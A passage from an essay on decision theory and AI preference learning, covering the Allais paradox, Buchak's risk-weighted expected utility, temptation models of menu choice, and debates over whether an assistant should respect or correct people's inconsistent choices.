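| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 to 11 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 12 to 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option he takes, so he ignored them, as the independence axiom requires. Both choices are then between a certain $1 million and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. He preferred the certain million, so he reversed his second choice and felt that he had "corrected an error".

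Infante and colleagues see no reason to think that Savage's way of resolving the conflict was the only correct one. He could also have kept his second choice and reversed his first, which would have satisfied expected utility just as well. Someone else might study the tickets and reverse neither choice, because in the first choice ticket 1 is the only way to end up with nothing, while in the second she will probably get nothing whatever she does.

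### Caution as a value

Buchak argues that a person who departs from expected utility can be perfectly rational. Suppose two people both prefer $50 to a coin flip between nothing and $100. One needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. The other values the second $50 as much as the first, but would rather be sure of getting something. Expected utility can explain both preferences only by assuming that each person values extra money less and less.

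This explanation predicts too much caution about large bets. Buchak cites Matthew Rabin's proof about a person who turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, however rich she is. If she maximises expected utility and values each extra dollar no more than the last, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any amount. Hardly anyone is that cautious. A learner that explained her refusal of small bets this way would turn down excellent large bets on her behalf.

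Buchak's alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, separates how much a person values each outcome from how much she minds risk. For a gamble with two outcomes,

value = u(worse) + r(p)·[u(better) − u(worse)]

where p is the chance of the better outcome and r is the person's risk function, which rises from 0 to 1. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an even chance of the better outcome gets a weight of only 0.25, so someone who values every dollar equally considers the coin flip worth $25. With more than two outcomes, the formula starts from the worst and adds each step up, weighted by r of the chance of doing at least that well.

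Suppose nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and the risk function is r(p) = p². The certain million has a risk-weighted utility of 1, and the gamble has one of 0.99²·1 + 0.10²·1 = 0.9901. In the second choice, the risk-weighted utility is 0.10²·2 = 0.02 for the chance of $5 million and 0.11²·1 = 0.0121 for the chance of $1 million. Both of the usual choices therefore maximise risk-weighted utility. Buchak regards the risk function as a person's way of pursuing her aims when she cannot be sure of achieving them all, rather than as a belief or a desire.

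Defenders of expected utility can instead redescribe the outcomes. A review of Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality* lists this response alongside calling the choices irrational. Getting nothing after turning down a certain million may be much worse than simply getting nothing. With the utilities above, that outcome would need a utility below −9 for the certain million to be the better option. But if a learner may redescribe the outcomes separately for every choice, it can explain any behaviour, and so it can no longer learn anything about her utilities from her choices.

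The main objection to Buchak's theory concerns what counts as an outcome. Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg argue that risk-weighted utility fails to explain the Allais choices when we apply it by its own rules, and Buchak (2017) responds to them in *Replies to Commentators*. Expected utility lets us replace a group of possible futures with their average, but under Buchak's theory this changes the answer, so an outcome has to include everything the person cares about. A guaranteed million is then not a certain outcome, since the winner may still fall ill or lose the money in a lawsuit.

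Thoma and Weisberg replace each prize with a bell curve of ways the chooser's life might turn out. The curve has a standard deviation of 0.2 on a scale where $1 million adds 1 to utility. With r(p) = p², the "certain" million is then worth 0.887 and the gamble 0.900, so the theory recommends the gamble. It can recover the usual choices if the standard deviation is 0.1 and the risk function is slightly steeper, but they find it implausible that anyone's future is so predictable. One could reply that people think about the prizes in isolation. A learner would then need to know how much of their life a person considers in each choice, because the same risk function has different implications at different levels of detail.

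*Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran, 2026) extends the theory to weights outside the range from 0 to 1, which lets it represent people who put the worst or the best possible outcome before everything else.

### The same choices, different advice

The traveller in the earlier example finds Dublin as good as a ticket with a 90 percent chance of Cardiff and a 10 percent chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is worth 0 to her, Cardiff is worth 1 and her risk function is p², then Dublin is worth 0.81. An assistant that treats the same curve as a bias, like the probability weighting in prospect theory, will also calculate 0.81. The two interpretations fit all her choices between such tickets equally well.

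The two readings lead to different bookings. If the site offers a ticket with an 85 percent chance of Cardiff, an assistant that corrects for the curve compares 0.85 with 0.81 for Dublin and books the ticket. An assistant that respects her caution compares 0.85², or 0.72, with 0.81 and books Dublin, as she would have done herself.

Buchak shows that if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, they separately determine her risk function and her utility function, the latter up to its zero point and unit. A learner with enough varied choices could therefore tell whether she wants only $50 or dislikes gambling. But it could not learn from any number of choices whether it should act on her risk function or correct for it.

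The Allais choices allow a third approach, which is to follow Savage. With the utilities of 0, 1 and 2 used above, the three approaches recommend:

| How the learner treats her choices | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Her caution is a value | Certain million | 10% chance of $5 million |
| Her caution is an error | Gamble | 10% chance of $5 million |
| Her second choice is an error, as Savage decided about his own | Certain million | 11% chance of $1 million |

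Infante and colleagues question whether the people who choose cautiously have made any error. The experimenter tells them the probabilities, and someone told that the chance of getting nothing is 1 percent will give that figure if asked. They behave as if they had misjudged the chances, but they need not have calculated expected utility with the wrong numbers.

Infante and colleagues accept some uses of the corrections. A doctor deciding for an unconscious patient may need a consistent set of utilities, but the patient's earlier answers may be inconsistent. The doctor can adjust those answers to fit expected utility, which Infante and colleagues call regularisation, without claiming to have discovered what the patient really wanted. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker acknowledged that the existence of true underlying preferences is controversial.

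### Eating the cake, preferring a menu without it

Temptation raises the same problem without any gambling. Suppose a woman orders cake whenever a restaurant serves it, but would rather go to a restaurant that serves only salad. In *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, Milli (2022) uses a model by the economists Gul and Pesendorfer to ask what a learner can infer about her.

In this model, each dish has a commitment utility c, which is how much she values it when she is not tempted, and a temptation utility t. At the table she orders the dish with the highest c + t. When she chooses a restaurant beforehand, she values its menu at

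(highest c + t on the menu) − (highest t on the menu)

The subtracted term is the loss from being tempted. Suppose salad has c = 5 and t = 0, and cake has c = 3 and t = 4. If the menu has both dishes, she orders the cake, because its c + t is 7 and the salad's is 5. Yet she values that menu at 7 − 4 = 3 and a menu with only salad at 5. If the cake's temptation utility were 1, she would order the salad, but she would still value the two-dish menu at only 5 − 1 = 4, because resisting the cake takes effort.

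Now compare her with a woman who simply likes cake:

| | Salad (c, t) | Cake (c, t) | Salad-only menu | Cake-only menu | Menu with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempted by cake | 5, 0 | 3, 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Likes cake | 3, 2 | 5, 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

For both women, c + t is 5 for salad and 7 for cake, so they always order the same dish. But one would choose the salad-only restaurant and the other the cake-only one. Milli proves that, whatever a person has ordered, another set of preferences fits her orders equally well and reverses her ranking of the dishes she would commit to. An assistant that sees only her orders cannot learn which restaurant to book, however many meals it observes.

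It can learn this by asking her to compare menus. Twenty dishes can form about a million menus, but in this model they fall into at most 210 groups, and she is indifferent between the menus within each group. Milli's method ranks all the menus, and for n dishes the number of questions it needs is roughly proportional to n²·log n. The method requires her to foresee her own temptation. A naive person, like Alice with her doughnuts, would see no reason to avoid a menu with cake.

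Milli aims to recover the diner's preferences over menus because the diner has them before temptation takes effect. Someone else might consider the choice at the table more authentic. Which preferences an assistant should serve depends on what we think it is trying to recover.

### What should the learner recover?

If preference is just choice, as in revealed preference theory, the woman has made no mistake. She prefers a restaurant without cake when she books and prefers cake when she orders. The assistant should therefore book the restaurant without cake, but order her cake if she ends up somewhere that serves it. But if she says the evening before, "Order me the salad tomorrow," and then asks for cake at the table, this view gives the assistant no reason to follow one instruction over the other.

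Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, also base welfare on choice, but let the assistant draw conclusions only where choices agree. They distinguish the options from what they call ancillary conditions, such as the time of the choice or the order in which the options appear. One option is unambiguously better than another if, in the situations that count, the person never chooses the second when the first is available. They prove that this ranking has no cycles, even if her choices do. Suppose she picks beach over city, city over mountains and mountains over beach, but picks the beach when all three are available. Then the beach is unambiguously better than the city, and the city is unambiguously better than the mountains, but the beach and the mountains are unranked.

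This approach keeps Savage's choice of the certain million, which he made both before and after he thought of the tickets. It leaves his other choice open, because he changed his mind. It also can't rank the cake against the salad if the woman chooses salad a day ahead and cake at the table. Bernheim and Rangel discuss such conflicts. Some people trust the earlier choice because she made it from a distance, while others trust the later one because she can properly appreciate the pleasure only in the moment. The assistant could rule out a stale sandwich that she never orders when anything else is available, but it could not rule out the cake.

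An analyst can get a more definite answer by excluding some choices from the evidence. If the analyst excludes choices made at the table, the remaining choices favor salad. Bernheim and Rangel want analysts to state such exclusions openly and to justify them by objective criteria where possible, because the choices do not show which ones to exclude.

Infante and colleagues reject the idea that a consistent set of preferences lies beneath people's choices. They argue that economists who correct those choices picture a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and unlimited information, but shares the feelings of an ordinary man called Joe. When Joe chooses between cream cake and fruit in a cafeteria, he takes whichever is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner knows exactly how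 much pleasure the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do him, but these facts may not settle which is better overall. If they don't, he can also take the more prominent one without making an error in reasoning. Removing Joe's limitations therefore may not reveal a preference for either.

Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are clear. If energy suppliers sell the same product at different prices, it is reasonable to assume that customers want to pay less. The traveller's overlooked baggage fee is a similar case. But there is no comparable reason to rank salad above cake. They also grant that a model of two conflicting selves may suit a drug user who repeatedly tries to quit, or a former user who deliberately avoids places that might cause a relapse. A woman who avoids restaurants that serve cake is in a similar position, and a record of the cake she has eaten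 would leave out the evidence of her avoidance. Infante and colleagues would rather have public decision-makers respect people's choices than reconstruct the preferences behind them. An assistant that followed this approach would let the woman choose the restaurant and then let her order.

Defenders of correction reply that it does not need an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* bases it on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together rather than how she reasons. This avoids the psychological objection, but Savage could have made his preferences fit together in more than one way. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* argues that approaches differ mainly in whether they require a person's true preferences to be the same in every context or give priority to consumer sovereignty. Requiring consistency from the woman with the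 cake means overruling at least one of her choices, while respecting both means accepting that what she should get depends on when she decides.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct their preferences from reasons and values such as health, honesty and beauty. Sometimes these values cannot be weighed on one scale. A person choosing between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a secure one without political freedom may find neither better, nor the two equally good. No utility function can represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore want AI systems to follow standards suited to their roles, such as the ideal of a good assistant, rather than preferences, and they want the people affected to negotiate those standards. *Toward a Theory of Value in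 AI Alignment* (2026) takes up their criticism and objects that current methods for fine-tuning language models treat people's preferences as uniform and unchanging.

By this standard, a good assistant might book the salad restaurant because the woman asked it to, but not lie to her about other restaurants' menus. The assistant does not have to decide which of her selves is the real one, but it still has to learn what she wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe judging whether an action is helpful as a matter of estimating the person's goals and then checking whether the action served them. For this task, they suggest assuming that people make good use of limited time and attention, and giving more weight to decisions made after longer thought. That would give her choice of restaurant more weight than her order at the table, provided she thought about the restaurant for longer.

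### Regret as evidence

Giving more weight to careful decisions is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, because a learner cannot infer it from behaviour alone. The essay *Normative assumptions* looks for others in how people understand themselves and each other. One source is regret. If the woman says the next day that she shouldn't have eaten the cake, a learner that treats regret as evidence of values will conclude that she values the salad more. Regret about a decision ("I knew it was wrong when I made it") also suggests that she was partly irrational, while regret about bad luck does not.

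People's judgements of each other's irrationality are another source of evidence about which departures are mistakes. Nobody thinks it irrational to prefer cereal at breakfast and curry at lunch, but most people think it irrational to pay more for something after hearing a large random number. According to the essay, such judgements rest on logic together with a theory of what should not matter. The essay describes two variations of the random-number experiment. In one, the seller compliments or insults the buyer instead of mentioning a number. In the other, the exchange is also broadcast to the world. The price the buyer will pay may change by the same amount in each case. According to the essay, the change is a bias with the random number, perfectly rational with the broadcast, and somewhere in between with the private insult, because people think dignity and reputation are worth caring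 about and random numbers are irrelevant.

Even losing money in a circle of trades does not by itself show that someone made a mistake. A commenter on the essay points out that the person might enjoy making the trades and regard the loss as the price of entertainment. To call the loss a mistake, we have to assume that people do not care about such enjoyment.

But regret and judgements of irrationality are behaviour too, like the traveller's remark about the baggage fee. The woman's friends may be on a diet, and that may be why she says she regrets the cake. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) extends the problem to everything people have written about bias, including all of psychology. A learner could predict all these words correctly without taking them as evidence of what people value, as it could with a dishonest politician's speeches.

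In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples of biases and preferences might be enough to teach the learner the difference, and it could then read psychology papers as their authors intended. In the pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences may be so entangled in the brain that the examples do not generalise, and the learner makes large errors wherever nobody has supplied labels. Greater intelligence would not help in that case, because the categories are not well defined.

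A commenter on Armstrong's essay suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. If the woman eats cake but approves of eating salad, something other than her values must explain the difference, since her values are the same in both cases. This could reduce the number of labels a learner needs. But she may approve of salad because she wants to seem disciplined, and then her approval is more biased than her choice. The learner would therefore also need an assumption about when people are candid, and according to *Normative assumptions*, different people and cultures are likely to resolve such conflicts very differently.
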